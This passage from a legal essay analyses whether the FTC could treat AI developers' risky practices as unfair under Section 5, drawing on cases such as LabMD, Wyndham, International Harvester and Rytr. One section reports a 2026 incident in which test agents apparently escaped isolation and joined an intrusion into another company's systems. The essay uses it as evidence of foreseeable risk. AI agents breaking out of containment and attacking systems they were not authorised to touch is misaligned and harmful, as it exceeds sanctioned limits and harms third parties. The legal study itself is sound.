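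The two scholars also see advantages in having the FTC bring the case. The Regulatory Review's *How the FTC Could Regulate Algorithmic Discrimination* (2024), a summary of their article, explains that a private plaintiff in federal court must allege a "concrete" and "particularized" injury. The FTC need only prove that injury is likely, and it is not bound by the arbitration clauses that keep many customers out of court.

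Their boldest claim is that a substantial injury can include harm to the "social standing" of a group of consumers overall. On this view, a face-recognition system that regularly fails for one demographic group injures the group's dignity, as well as inconveniencing the people whose phones will not unlock. The group's injury would therefore be more than the sum of individual losses. If courts accepted this argument, the FTC would have at least one example of a collective injury under Section 5.

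There are substantial objections to treating discrimination as an unfair practice. The FTC first did so in a case against Passport, a group of car dealerships that it accused of charging racially discriminatory fees and borrowing costs. Two commissioners dissented. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of them, Noah Phillips, argued that the FTC Act is not an anti-discrimination statute. The CFPB also abandoned its appeal in 2025 against the Texas decision that blocked it from treating discrimination as unfair, which left that decision in place.

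Gillis and colleagues are sympathetic to using unfairness law against biased algorithms, but they find that regulators have left basic questions open, such as what counts as a substantial injury when a lending algorithm treats applicants differently. They also argue that unfairness is a separate test from established discrimination law, so the FTC could not simply apply that law's answers. It would be especially hard to base a claim on injury to dignity, because the FTC said in 1980 that emotional harm would not ordinarily make a practice unfair.

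The argument about software makers is the stronger part of the case, because *Neovi* and *Accusearch* both held a company responsible for harm to people who were not its customers. Neither decision supports treating lost social standing as an injury. Even if the FTC could treat it as one, that would not be enough to cover damage to society as a whole. The people a face-recognition system fails are a definite group, many of them bought the phone, and a long line of civil rights laws recognises discrimination as a wrong. A general loss of trust in the news affects no definite group, most of the people it harms did not buy the product, and no similar line of laws recognises it as a wrong.

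## Harm that has not happened yet

When the FTC sued Qchex and Abika.com, their victims had already lost money or privacy. A catastrophic risk has no such victims until the harm occurs, and a common objection to relying on consumer law is that it is enforced only after somebody gets hurt.

The statute does not require that harm has already happened. Section 45(n) covers a practice that "causes or is likely to cause" substantial injury, and the FTC has sued companies over lax data security without naming anyone who had lost anything. But courts have rarely had to decide how likely the injury must be, and that question could decide almost any case about an AI catastrophe.

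### Likely, speculative or significant

The difficulty goes back to the FTC's 1980 letter, which ruled out "merely speculative" harms but accepted, in a footnote, a "significant risk of concrete harm". When Congress wrote § 45(n) fourteen years later, it used "likely" instead of either phrase and did not define it.

The three terms lead to the same result in easy cases. A heater that catches fire in one home in fifty poses a significant risk, and a fear with no evidence behind it is speculative. They lead to different results for a grave danger with a low probability and some evidence behind it. Such a danger is more than speculative, but few people would call it likely.

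The letter's example of an unwarranted safety risk came from a 1973 settlement with Philip Morris, which had given out free razor blades in a way that could put them in the hands of small children. Because the company settled, no court tested the theory.

The footnote may also let the FTC avoid having to prove that injury is "likely". The commissioners treated a significant risk as one form of substantial injury, so a company that exposes people to such a risk has arguably already caused the injury. The Ninth Circuit repeated the footnote's wording in *Neovi*, although the victims there had lost money. The argument is useful in California, where Ninth Circuit decisions bind federal judges and several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters. But it helps the FTC only a little, because someone must still decide how large a risk has to be to count as "significant".

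### The tractor fires

In *International Harvester*, the FTC (1984) considered a manufacturer whose gasoline tractors could spray hot fuel over the driver. The tank sat close to the engine, so the gasoline could boil and build up pressure. If the driver then loosened the cap, fuel shot out, reaching twenty feet in one of the company's tests, and a spark or hot exhaust could ignite it. The company began receiving reports of this in 1955 but did not fully warn its customers until 1980.

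Harvester had made about 1.3 million of these tractors since 1939. The FTC knew of twelve accidents that caused injuries, one of them fatal, a rate of less than 0.001% over more than forty years. The commissioners decided that the company had not deceived anyone, since a tractor with so small a risk was still fit for normal use. But they held that its failure to warn was unfair because the injuries, though few, were severe. They issued no order because the company had already warned its customers and stopped making gasoline tractors.

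The FTC later relied on this case to argue that a low probability of harm can be enough, but the case gives that argument only limited support. One man had died and eleven other people had been burned, so the commissioners did not need to decide how likely a future injury must be. Any one tractor was very unlikely to burn its driver, but with 1.3 million of them on farms, some drivers were almost certain to be burned. By contrast, an improbable disaster that could happen only once may never happen at all.

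Two footnotes in the opinion are more helpful for AI. In one, the commissioners wrote that they could bring an unfairness case over likely rather than actual injury, though this was "not the usual practice". In the other, they told a dissenting colleague that they would measure risk by the accident rate where they had decades of records, and by "the most probative indirect evidence" they could find where they had no experience of a problem. They also warned that talk of danger without any measure of its probability could not produce workable rules.

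### Three break-ins at Wyndham

The Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015) concerned three break-ins by hackers into a hotel company's computer systems in 2008 and 2009. The FTC alleged that Wyndham let its hotels store card details in readable text, and that at least one hotel's system used "micros" as both user name and password. Wyndham allegedly learned of the second break-in only after two months, when customers complained about fraudulent charges. In all, the hackers obtained the card details of more than 619,000 people, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud.

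Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals victimise the business itself. The judges disagreed, pointing out that under the statute, conduct can be unfair "before actual injury occurs". They also described the test in § 45(n) as a cost-benefit analysis that considers the "probability and expected size" of the harm.

Both remarks would help the FTC in a case based on risk, but the court did not need either one to decide the appeal, because hackers had already stolen the data and used it. The court held that the FTC may use unfairness law against poor cybersecurity, and that Wyndham had fair notice that the statute could apply to its conduct. It declined to decide whether the FTC had properly alleged each element of unfairness, and it assumed that Wyndham's conduct was unfair when it considered fair notice. There had been no trial, so the judges also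 took the FTC's allegations as true.

### LabMD and the missing victims

The FTC's case against LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, raised the question more directly, because nobody was known to have misused the data. *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (Tjoflat, 2018) describes how the company exposed its patients' records. Against company policy, someone had installed LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on the billing manager's computer. The manager set it to share her documents folder. From July 2007 to May 2008, that folder held a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of 9,300 people. Between two and five million people were logged in to the file-sharing network at any given time.

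A data security company called Tiversa downloaded the file in February 2008 and then tried to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file. The FTC issued its complaint in 2013.

An administrative law judge dismissed the case in 2015. He took "likely" to mean that injury was probable, not merely possible. According to AGG's *FTC Establishes a Low Bar for Consumer Harm in Data Security Cases*, a law firm's summary, he found no complaints or injuries linked to the file and little likelihood that it would cause harm.

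In July 2016 the FTC's commissioners unanimously reversed the dismissal of the LabMD case. They held that a "significant risk" of injury was enough, and that a practice could be unfair if the potential injury was large, "even if the likelihood of the injury occurring is low". Their main argument, according to Hogan Lovells' *FTC Unanimously Overturns Dismissal of LabMD Security Practices Case*, was that Congress had approved the 1980 letter's approach of considering the probability of harm together with its severity. They also relied on the tractor and hotel cases. As a separate ground, they found that exposing people's medical details was itself a substantial injury.

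The Eleventh Circuit suspended the FTC's order that November while LabMD appealed. The FTC had cited dictionaries that define "likely" as "probable" or "reasonably expected". The judges consulted the same dictionaries and concluded that both definitions set a higher threshold than the FTC had used. They refused to read the word as including "something that has a low likelihood" (quoted in *Court grants stay in FTC v. LabMD*, 2016).

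The Eleventh Circuit's ruling is the most direct appeals court decision in this line of cases on the word "likely", but it was preliminary. The law firm WilmerHale's *Eleventh Circuit Grants Stay of FTC Order Against LabMD* explains that on this point LabMD had to show only a substantial case on a serious legal question. The judges also did not set the threshold at 50%. They accepted that the FTC could reasonably reject LabMD's definition of "likely" as a "high probability of occurring". A harm with a 30% chance of happening might therefore still count as likely.

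In 2018 the same court threw out the FTC's order as too vague to enforce. In an opinion by Judge Tjoflat, the court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security had invaded people's privacy and was unfair, so it neither approved nor finally rejected the FTC's interpretation of "likely".

### The need for an established policy

The 2018 opinion contains another obstacle for the FTC. Tjoflat wrote that the agency must base its standards of unfairness on "clear and well-established" policies from the Constitution, statutes or the common law. On this view, a practice that causes substantial injury is not unfair unless it also violates such a policy. He inferred that the FTC's case against LabMD rested on the common law of negligence.

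This requirement is hard to reconcile with its sources. In 1980 the FTC wrote that a policy should be clear and well established to the extent that the agency relied heavily on it, but that without such a policy the agency could still act on "convincing independent evidence" of injury. Section 45(n) permits but does not require the FTC to consider public policy. The court also assumed that LabMD's conduct was unfair, so one can argue that the requirement did not affect the result and does not bind later courts.

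An AI developer could still benefit from the Eleventh Circuit's opinion. A company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, and a large developer has customers in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, the three states that the Eleventh Circuit covers.

If a developer took careless risks with a dangerous model, the FTC could cite negligence law to show how careful the developer should have been, but not to show that creating a risk is wrongful by itself. Under the definition that Tjoflat quotes, a careless person is liable for "an invasion of an interest of another", so somebody must already have suffered a harm. A developer that risks other people's lives but harms nobody owes them nothing under negligence law. To show that creating a risk is wrongful, the FTC would do better to cite statutes that restrict dangerous things in advance, such as the federal controls on who may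 possess certain pathogens.

### D-Link and Kochava

In *FTC v. D-Link Systems* (2017), the FTC accused a maker of routers and internet-connected cameras of leaving serious security flaws in its devices. A federal judge in northern California dismissed the unfairness claim. The FTC had not identified anyone whose data had been stolen or whose camera had been hacked, and the judge thought the complaint showed only that injury was possible.

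The judge let some of the deception claims continue and suggested that the unfairness claim would be stronger if it argued that buyers had overpaid for a device less secure than advertised. Those losses may be substantial when added together. The overpayment is a present loss, even though the security risk lies in the future. The same argument could work for an AI company's customers, but not for people who aren't customers, because they have paid nothing.

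The *Kochava* litigation over location data shows what a court may require when harm has not happened yet. In 2023 a federal court in Idaho accepted that selling such data could injure people by exposing them to stalking or discrimination. It dismissed the complaint because the FTC had alleged only that these harms could happen, not that they were likely. The FTC rewrote the complaint with more detail about what the data revealed and how buyers could connect it to particular people, and in 2024 the same judge let the case proceed. He held only that the allegations would be sufficient if proven, and did not find that anyone had been harmed.

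The FTC can enforce consumer law before a disaster happens. It sued LabMD, D-Link and Kochava over what might happen to people's data, and in Kochava's case a court agreed that it could sue on that basis. Alston & Bird's *FTC Overrules LabMD Dismissal, Finds Unfair Data Security Practices* reports that the commissioners said Section 5 has a "prophylactic purpose", meaning that the agency can step in before harm occurs.

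The risks in these cases were familiar, though. Thieves often steal personal data, so a judge knows roughly what tends to follow when a company leaves Social Security numbers exposed. Judges have no comparable experience with epidemics that began with a chatbot.

### Two readings of "likely"

The administrative judge in *LabMD* read the statute to require the FTC to show that injury is more likely than not (the "probable" reading). The commissioners who overruled him read it to mean that the FTC may multiply the probability of an injury by its size, so that a severe enough injury makes up for a low probability (the "expected harm" reading).

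A hypothetical developer releases a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an epidemic that would kill a million people. The expected number of deaths is 100. This is an average over many imagined releases, and in nearly all of them nobody dies.

A 1 in 10,000 chance is 0.01%, so the release falls far short of the "probable" reading. It may satisfy the "expected harm" reading, because 100 deaths is much worse than the tractor company's entire record of harm. The FTC would still have to prove the probability and satisfy the other conditions in § 45(n).

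The "probable" reading fits ordinary English and stops the agency from acting on remote fears. But under this reading, a 40% chance of a million deaths would not legally count as harm, which is hard to defend as a way to protect people.

The "expected harm" reading is closer to how insurers and safety engineers treat risk, but it makes the word "likely" almost meaningless. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth comes to 800 expected deaths, so the FTC could justify intervening against nearly anything if it imagined a large enough disaster.

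A court could compromise by accepting a lower probability for graver harms while still excluding very unlikely ones. Even that would probably not help the FTC with a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is a "low likelihood" by any normal standard.

The law has also become less favorable to the FTC since 2016. When the Eleventh Circuit suspended the *LabMD* order, it asked whether the FTC's interpretation was reasonable. The judges saw "compelling reasons" to think it might not be, according to Inside Privacy's *Appellate Court Stays Enforcement of FTC's LabMD Order*. In 2024 the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges must decide the best reading of a statute themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable one. The FTC struggled under the more deferential standard and is unlikely to find the new one easier.

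The dispute matters much less for rare harms spread across many users. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines to one in 100,000 of its 100 million users. Some of those 1,000 people will almost certainly get hurt, as with the tractors, so the FTC could satisfy either reading.

### Proving the probability

TechFreedom, a think tank that criticised the *LabMD* case, argued that the FTC must prove actual harm or its likelihood by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that its claim is more likely true than false. This standard concerns the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk, so it is separate from the "probable" reading. In the invented epidemic case, if a court accepted the "expected harm" reading, the FTC would have to prove that the chance of an epidemic was probably at least 1 in 10,000, not that an epidemic would probably happen.

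For the tractors, the FTC could count the accidents and divide by the number of machines. For an event that has never happened, it would have to estimate the chance of each step that leads to the disaster. Suppose that four things must go wrong in the epidemic example:

1. a malicious user gets past the model's safeguards;
2. the model gives him help that he could not find elsewhere;
3. he succeeds in making the pathogen;
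4. the disease spreads before health authorities can contain it.

If each of the four steps has a 1 in 10 chance once the earlier ones have happened, the overall chance is 1 in 10,000 and the expected deaths are 100. If the chance at each step is actually 1 in 5, the overall chance is 1 in 625 and the expected deaths are 1,600. If it is 1 in 20, the overall chance is 1 in 160,000 and the expected deaths are about six. Competent experts could easily disagree by a factor of two at every step, and in a lawsuit each side would hire experts whose estimates helped its case.

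By testing, a developer can measure how often its safeguards fail and compare what people achieve with and without the model. It is much harder to test whether a real attacker would carry out the laboratory work successfully or how quickly a health service would respond.

The FTC would have one advantage if it tried the case in its own tribunal. As Tjoflat notes, a court reviewing the agency's findings of fact asks only whether "substantial evidence" supports them, which is a lower standard than a preponderance. The judges might therefore accept the FTC's estimate of the risk even if they would have estimated it differently, but they would still decide for themselves whether a risk of that size counts as "likely".

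### What the 2026 break-in changes

Before July 2026, an AI company could have called it speculation that its agents might leave a test environment and attack a stranger's computers. That would be much harder after the Hugging Face incident. In Wyndham's appeal, the Third Circuit said it would be "particularly implausible" to call the second and third break-ins unforeseeable. OpenAI would be in much the same position if its agents broke into another company through a similar failure. Other developers could say that their systems are different, but they too could have read the published reports.

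The incident is therefore good evidence that agents can cause unauthorised intrusions, which the FTC could now describe as a significant risk of concrete harm. It is weaker evidence of catastrophic risk. It shows that isolation can fail, that hundreds of agents can join the same attack, and that a company can overlook early warnings. These findings are much more relevant to whether dangerous agents could escape than to whether they could then kill large numbers of people.

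Suppose the FTC estimated the chance that AI agents disable a power grid by multiplying the probabilities of four steps, the first being that the agents escape. If it raised the probability of escape from 1 in 10 to almost certain, its overall estimate would rise about tenfold, even though the other three steps would be as uncertain as before.

One incident also does not establish a rate. To estimate one, the FTC would need to know how many similar tests had ended without trouble, and it could demand that information from the companies. OpenAI had weakened the models' safeguards for the test, so its released products may behave differently. Even so, the incident is the kind of indirect evidence that the commissioners in *International Harvester* said they would use when they had no record of accidents.

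### The FTC staff's view of extinction

The FTC may not want to bring such a case. In a January 2025 statement on AI and consumer harm, FTC staff wrote that "speculation about human extinction is well beyond the FTC's immediate concerns". They listed commercial surveillance, fraud, impersonation and illegal discrimination as examples of the harm the agency was watching.

The sentence describes the agency's priorities and does not interpret the statute. Staff cannot bind the commissioners, the word "immediate" allows for a later change of position, and the statement predates the Hugging Face incident by eighteen months. A developer's lawyers would still quote it to argue that the agency's own staff regarded the worst AI risks as speculative.

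In the same statement, FTC staff asked companies to prevent harm before they release a product. They cited the FTC's case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that used facial recognition to look for shoplifters and allegedly took no reasonable steps to check the software's accuracy first. The staff evidently believed Section 5 can require testing in advance. But by the time the FTC sued, the software had allegedly flagged innocent shoppers as thieves.

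## Avoidable injury and the weighing of costs against benefits

Besides proving a likely and substantial injury, the FTC must show that consumers could not reasonably have avoided it and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The avoidability requirement is mainly an obstacle to claims on behalf of users. Weighing the injury against the benefits can defeat any claim, and the result often depends on what the FTC chooses to weigh.

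### When a consumer could have avoided the harm

A consumer can avoid an injury beforehand by anticipating it and choosing something else, or afterwards by undoing or limiting the damage. Beales considers both possibilities in the FTC's case against Philips, which allegedly mailed some customers' rebate cheques months late. The customers had already bought the products, so they could not choose another seller, and they could do nothing to reduce the loss once the cheques were late.

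Customers of the pest-control company Orkin were similarly stuck. They had contracts for lifetime termite protection at a fixed annual fee, and in 1980 Orkin raised the fee on 207,000 of these contracts. Each customer paid only about $7 more a year, but Orkin took in over $7.5 million from the increase.

The existence of a remedy does not by itself make an injury reasonably avoidable. In its 1980 letter, the FTC said that suing for damages, like hiring experts to test products, may be too expensive to be practical for an individual.

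A warning gives an AI company a better defence. ICLE, a research centre that applies economics to law, quoted several from companies' terms of service in its 2026 comments to the FTC. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic tells users to confirm answers independently before relying on them. ICLE adds that dissatisfied users can switch to a competing chatbot. A company that gave such a warning could argue that the user who claimed an invented tax deduction should have checked the rule herself, and a court might well agree.

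A warning is a weaker defence when the user can't act on it. Someone who lets an agent manage her files cannot inspect every command before it runs, and a general warning about errors does not tell her that the agent sometimes deletes backups. Switching to a competitor does not help someone already hurt by a single bad answer. The FTC has also recognised that some buyers are less able to protect themselves, such as seriously ill cancer patients offered fraudulent cures. It could argue the same about someone in a mental health crisis who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot.

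Strangers rarely face this obstacle. In another case that Beales describes, the FTC accused Brian Westby of advertising an adult website with bulk emails that appeared to come from other people's addresses. Thousands of undeliverable messages bounced back to those people, often along with angry replies. They had no dealings with Westby and no way to protect themselves. The same is true of someone infected in an outbreak that was started with a model's help. She would never see a warning in the model's terms of service, and could do little about it if she did.

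A hacked business is a harder case, because the developer could argue that the business should have protected itself. That argument might succeed if the business had ignored a free security update for a year, but not if the agent used a flaw that nobody knew about.

### What the FTC weighs

The FTC weighs the injury against the practice's benefits to consumers or competition. In 1980 it gave the example of a seller who leaves out complex technical data, which makes it harder for customers to choose but may lower the price. The FTC also considers the burden its remedy would place on society. It does not count a benefit that only the company enjoys. Beales mentions a card-processing company that allegedly added undisclosed fees to small businesses' contracts, which benefited only the company.

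The FTC has to prove that the benefits of a practice do not outweigh the injury, because § 45(n) lets it act only if that is so. Read literally, the wording lets the FTC act when the two are equal, but Beales thinks it should not act when they are close.

Most of the cases Beales describes were clear-cut. The tractor company could have warned farmers about the fuel hazard at very little cost. Westby's false addresses had no benefit to consumers, so Beales thinks the injury did not need to be especially large. The FTC sometimes allowed practices that had real benefits. In 1984 it considered barring lenders from charging borrowers for the legal costs of collecting a debt, but decided against it, partly because borrowers might then contest more cases and drive up total legal costs.

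One of Beales's examples is particularly relevant to general-purpose AI because the harm came from a new use of the same technology. Telephone companies charge calls to the line they come from, without asking for a PIN. This allows some fraud, but customers benefit enormously from the convenience. When sellers of adult entertainment and psychic advice used the system to collect payment, the unauthorised charges outweighed the benefits.

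### Weighing the model or the missing safeguard

The statute applies to an "act or practice", and the FTC can define the practice as releasing a frontier model without a particular safeguard. The only benefits that count are then those of leaving the safeguard out. If the FTC instead had to weigh the harm from misuse against all the benefits of the model, which may help millions of people write, program and do research, it would nearly always lose.

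The following numbers are invented. A model brings its users $2 billion of benefits a year, and criminals use it to break into strangers' computers, causing $60 million of harm. The developer could have checked the identity of anyone who asks for advanced hacking help. The check would have prevented $45 million of the harm. It would have cost $5 million to run and cost honest security researchers another $10 million in delays and mistaken refusals.

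| Invented figures, per year | Weighing the whole model | Weighing the missing check |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | $60 million | $45 million that the check would have prevented |
| Benefits | $2 billion | $15 million saved by leaving the check out |
| Result | Benefits outweigh the injury | Benefits do not outweigh the injury |

On the same facts, the developer passes the test by a wide margin in the first column and fails it in the second. The FTC could still lose under the narrower comparison. If the check wrongly turned away enough researchers to cost them $50 million, leaving it out would save $55 million and the developer would pass.

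The FTC's practice supports the narrower comparison. In *International Harvester*, the commissioners weighed the failure to warn, not the overall value of the tractors. Beales takes the same approach to credit card fraud. He concludes that requiring photo identification for every purchase would probably do more harm than the fraud, because it would inconvenience shoppers and damage mail-order and online shopping.

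A developer could reasonably object that this makes it too easy to judge in hindsight. After almost any accident, someone can name a cheap measure that would have prevented it, but adopting every such measure in advance would be expensive. To answer this objection, the FTC would need evidence that the particular danger and its remedy were apparent when the developer released the model.

### The Rytr case

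The FTC's best-known attempt to apply this test to a generative AI tool involved Rytr, a small company with an AI writing assistant. For $29 a month, a subscriber could generate unlimited text for 43 purposes, including emails, blogs, song lyrics and "Testimonial & Review". According to the FTC's *Complaint*, issued in September 2024, a user who typed little more than "dog shampoo" with that last option received a review written as if by a delighted owner whose dog was shedding less.

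The FTC alleged that 24 Rytr subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, including one who produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services and another who produced over 39,200 in a single month for "replica" designer handbags and watches. It charged Rytr with giving others the means to deceive and with unfairness. To support the unfairness charge, it said that shoppers could not avoid the injury because they could not tell the fake reviews from real ones, and that the tool had no benefits because its "likely only use" was to help subscribers post fake reviews.

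Rytr settled and agreed to a ban on offering any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* reports that the commissioners split 3–2 along party lines, with Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson dissenting.

On the unfairness charge, Holyoak (2024) pointed out in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that the FTC had not identified a single Rytr review that anyone had posted, so it was guessing at the injury. She also thought it had ignored the tool's benefits. A draft might help an honest customer write a review he would otherwise never have written, and might remind him of something worth mentioning. For example, a dog owner who read the line about shedding might recall that her own dog was shedding more, and say so.

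The lack of evidence of injury was a serious weakness. Holyoak's account of the benefits is less convincing for the heaviest users, since no one who generated 83,000 reviews of movers could have been describing that many real experiences. She conceded in a footnote that some of the high-volume drafts seemed likely to be fake reviews if used.

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) dealt mainly with the other charge. Ferguson wrote that the FTC could ban a product that had no real use except deception, and that he might have supported the case if Rytr's tool had been such a product. But he argued that supplying a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is illegal only if the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will misuse it. Otherwise, he wrote, the FTC could also prosecute the makers of pencils and word processors. He compared the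 case to a 1984 Supreme Court decision that allowed the sale of Betamax video recorders, even though people could use them to copy television programmes illegally.

Both sides argued mostly about the tool as a whole, but the FTC could have brought a narrower case based on its allegation that Rytr set no limit on the number of reviews. Three consumer groups asked the agency to make Rytr restrict output when a user was clearly generating reviews in bulk. In December, the FTC (2024) replied that its ban was broad enough, and it made the order final without changes. A cap of, say, 50 reviews a month would have hardly burdened honest reviewers, so the FTC could have met the balancing condition much more easily by challenging the lack of a cap. It would still have needed evidence that the reviews were likely to hurt someone.

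The order lasted a year. On 22 December 2025 the FTC, now chaired by Ferguson, set it aside with Rytr's consent. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners wrote that the complaint contained no facts showing that the tool had injured consumers or was likely to, or that any harm outweighed the benefits. On the first charge, they found no allegation that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that customers were using its reviews to break the law. They concluded that the order protected nobody and therefore "unduly burdens AI innovation". A White House plan had told the agency to look for such burdens in its past orders.

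The FTC also wrote to companies about its 2024 rule against fake reviews. The law firm Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* interprets this as a shift from pursuing the tool to pursuing those who publish the reviews.

### Tools with many lawful uses

No court ruled on Rytr, so neither the 2024 complaint nor the 2025 order binds judges, and later commissioners could change course again. For now, the order suggests that the FTC will not challenge a general-purpose model just because criminals might use it. Nearly every AI developer could quote the commissioners' point that consumers benefit from new tools "even though almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses".

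The FTC could still bring an unfairness case without contradicting what it said about Rytr in the order, if it could show that real victims had lost money and that a developer had left out a cheap safeguard. The commissioners discussed knowledge only in connection with the first charge and did not add it to the unfairness test. Under *Neovi*, the Qchex case, the injury need only be predictable.

There are still good reasons to be cautious about holding developers liable for misuse. The App Association, a technology trade group, argues that ensuring a tool cannot facilitate harm can be prohibitively expensive, and that liability should fall mainly on whoever misuses it. TechFreedom worries that if developers were liable for misuse they should have known about but didn't, they would have to investigate their customers as banks do. TechFreedom would hold developers liable only if they knew of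 the misuse or deliberately avoided knowing.

The benefits of a new technology are also harder to measure than the harms. A fraud victim can report how much she lost, but nobody records the small business that survived because a chatbot helped with its accounts. An agency that counts only what it can document will tend to restrict too much. Ferguson went further in his dissent, arguing that the government should "stay our hand" because nobody yet understands AI's potential.

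The harms are uncertain too, so uncertainty does not clearly favour the developer. The stronger reply to the case for caution is that leaving out a safeguard is the developer's own conduct, even if someone else does the damage, just as printing unverified cheques was Qchex's own conduct. Ferguson's pencil comparison also overlooks that a company running a model on its own servers can refuse particular requests and limit how much one customer generates, whereas a pencil maker cannot stop a forger without stopping everyone else who writes.

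This reply is weaker for a developer that publishes its model's weights, because users can often remove the safeguards from their own copies. A safeguard that they can easily remove prevents little injury, so the FTC could show little benefit from requiring it. The FTC could instead challenge the decision to publish the weights, but it would then have to weigh the injury against everything that honest users gain from them.

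It is also weaker if criminals can switch to another company's model. Under *Neovi*, the developer could not use this to deny causation, but it could still argue that its safeguard would have done little good, which matters when weighing costs against benefits.

Ferguson seems to accept that a company can't blame anyone else for what an agent does when the company runs the agent itself. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that in September 2026 Ferguson objected to describing agents as if they were people, because it could shield companies from responsibility for what their tools do. That is compatible with his position on Rytr, because Rytr's customers decided for themselves whether to post a review.

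### A very large loss that will probably never happen

Balancing becomes much less reliable when the injury is a catastrophe. Suppose the invented model with $2 billion of annual benefits also has a 1 in 50,000 chance each year of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $200 million a year, a tenth of the whole model's benefits. But if a safeguard costing $15 million a year would halve the risk, it would prevent $100 million of expected loss, so leaving it out would fail the test.

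If the chance is instead 1 in 500,000, the same safeguard would prevent only $10 million of expected loss, and leaving it out would pass the cost-benefit test. The legal result therefore depends on a tenfold difference in a probability that nobody can measure. The FTC would also have to prove that such an unlikely injury is "likely" and that the safeguard halves the risk, although no disaster has ever happened with or without it.

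Expected loss may be the wrong measure. People routinely pay more for fire insurance than their average loss from fires, because losing a house would ruin them. A society might similarly accept a large cost to avoid a small chance of a disaster from which it could not recover. Section 45(n) does not specify whether the FTC should give such a loss extra weight, how it should compare deaths with money, or whether convenience for a model's users can make up for the deaths of people who never used it. Beales accepts that safety and cost are hard to compare, but insists that the FTC should make the comparison openly. This advice is sensible for a tractor warning, where almost any value placed on a life gives the same answer, but much less helpful when the answer depends on the value chosen.

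If the FTC may count a remote chance of an epidemic as an injury, the developer will want to count a remote chance that its model helps cure a common cancer as a benefit, and a court would struggle to admit one and exclude the other. The FTC could avoid much of this problem by challenging the developer's failure to use a safeguard that would barely affect medical research, since the cure would be about as likely with that safeguard as without it.

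## Developers and uses outside the FTC's reach

Even a strong unfairness case fails if Section 5 does not cover the developer or its conduct. Most leading AI developers are for-profit companies, so the FTC can usually sue them. Coverage is doubtful for nonprofits, models that a company uses only internally, and models that anyone can download for free.

### The profit test

Section 5 applies to "persons, partnerships, or corporations", except in a few industries such as banking and airlines. The definition of "corporation" in Justia's *15 U.S.C. § 44* (2023) is narrower than the ordinary meaning and covers a company or association only if it is "organized to carry on business for its own profit or that of its members".

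The leading case on the FTC's authority over nonprofits is *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). The association was exempt from federal income tax and had about 19,000 members, including roughly three-quarters of the state's practising dentists. The FTC accused it of restricting truthful advertising about the price and quality of dental work. The association replied that the FTC had no authority over a nonprofit.

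The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that defence. The association gave its members access to favourable insurance and loans, and it lobbied, litigated and ran marketing campaigns for them. The justices set no minimum share of its work that had to serve the dentists' profits, but they required a "proximate relation to lucre". They suggested that a body devoted solely to professional education might be exempt, even though better dentistry eventually affects what dentists earn.

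An industry group that lobbied for AI companies would look much like the dental association, but one that only published safety research for them would have a better claim to be exempt from the FTC's jurisdiction.

A pure nonprofit laboratory has no profit-seeking members, so *California Dental* would not give the FTC jurisdiction over it. In *Community Blood Bank v. FTC* (1969), the Eighth Circuit set aside an order against a nonprofit blood bank, holding that the FTC had no power over a corporation that does business only for charitable purposes and makes no profit for itself or its members. A charity could therefore train a powerful model, charge for access to cover its costs, and remain outside Section 5. This gap has little practical effect while frontier training is so expensive that developers need investors. OpenAI, for example, started as a nonprofit but set up a profit-making arm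 in 2019 to raise money.

An organisation does not escape the FTC's jurisdiction just by calling itself a charity. In 2026 the World Professional Association for Transgender Health asked the FTC to cancel a demand for information about medical treatment for minors, arguing in part that it was a nonprofit. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, FTC chairman Ferguson replied that the agency would look at how the group actually operated, including its main purpose, how far related companies or individuals benefited, and whether anyone used it as a device to make money. He also cited a Supreme Court remark that "extraordinary salaries" can be profit under another name. That could matter for an AI charity that pays its researchers millions, although the charity could answer that it must match what companies offer.

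Ferguson distinguished the FTC's power to sue from its power to investigate, which extends to any legal entity. The FTC can therefore demand records from a nonprofit evaluator such as METR even if it could never sue that evaluator under Section 5. His reasoning has hardly been tested. According to Law360's *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Federal Trade Commission et al* (2026), a federal judge found in May that a demand to the Endocrine Society in the same investigation was probably retaliation for the society's guidelines. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refocuses Investigations of Three Transgender Health Groups* (2026) reports that the FTC withdrew its demands in June, citing developments in a separate court case.

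### A charity that controls a company

Since OpenAI's recapitalisation in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has controlled OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation that runs the business and has outside investors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires directors of such companies to balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. But it defines these companies as for-profit corporations, so their public purpose does not take them outside § 44.

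The FTC would rarely need to sue the foundation, because an order against the company would bind the business that trains and sells the models. The foundation's status would matter more if it trained a dangerous model itself and passed the results to the company. The FTC could argue that the foundation was working for the company's profit, but § 44 refers to the profit of an organisation's "members", and a company that a foundation controls is not obviously its member.

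Two trial courts have dealt differently with nonprofits that allegedly enriched a related business. In 2004 a federal court in Maryland let the FTC proceed against AmeriDebt, a nonprofit credit counsellor, over claims that it channelled money to a for-profit affiliate. In 2024 a court in Arizona dismissed the FTC's claims against Grand Canyon University, a nonprofit that paid much of its revenue to an education company, but let the claims against the company continue. The Arizona result would be tolerable in OpenAI's case, since the FTC could still sue its for-profit company, which has most of the staff, models and money.

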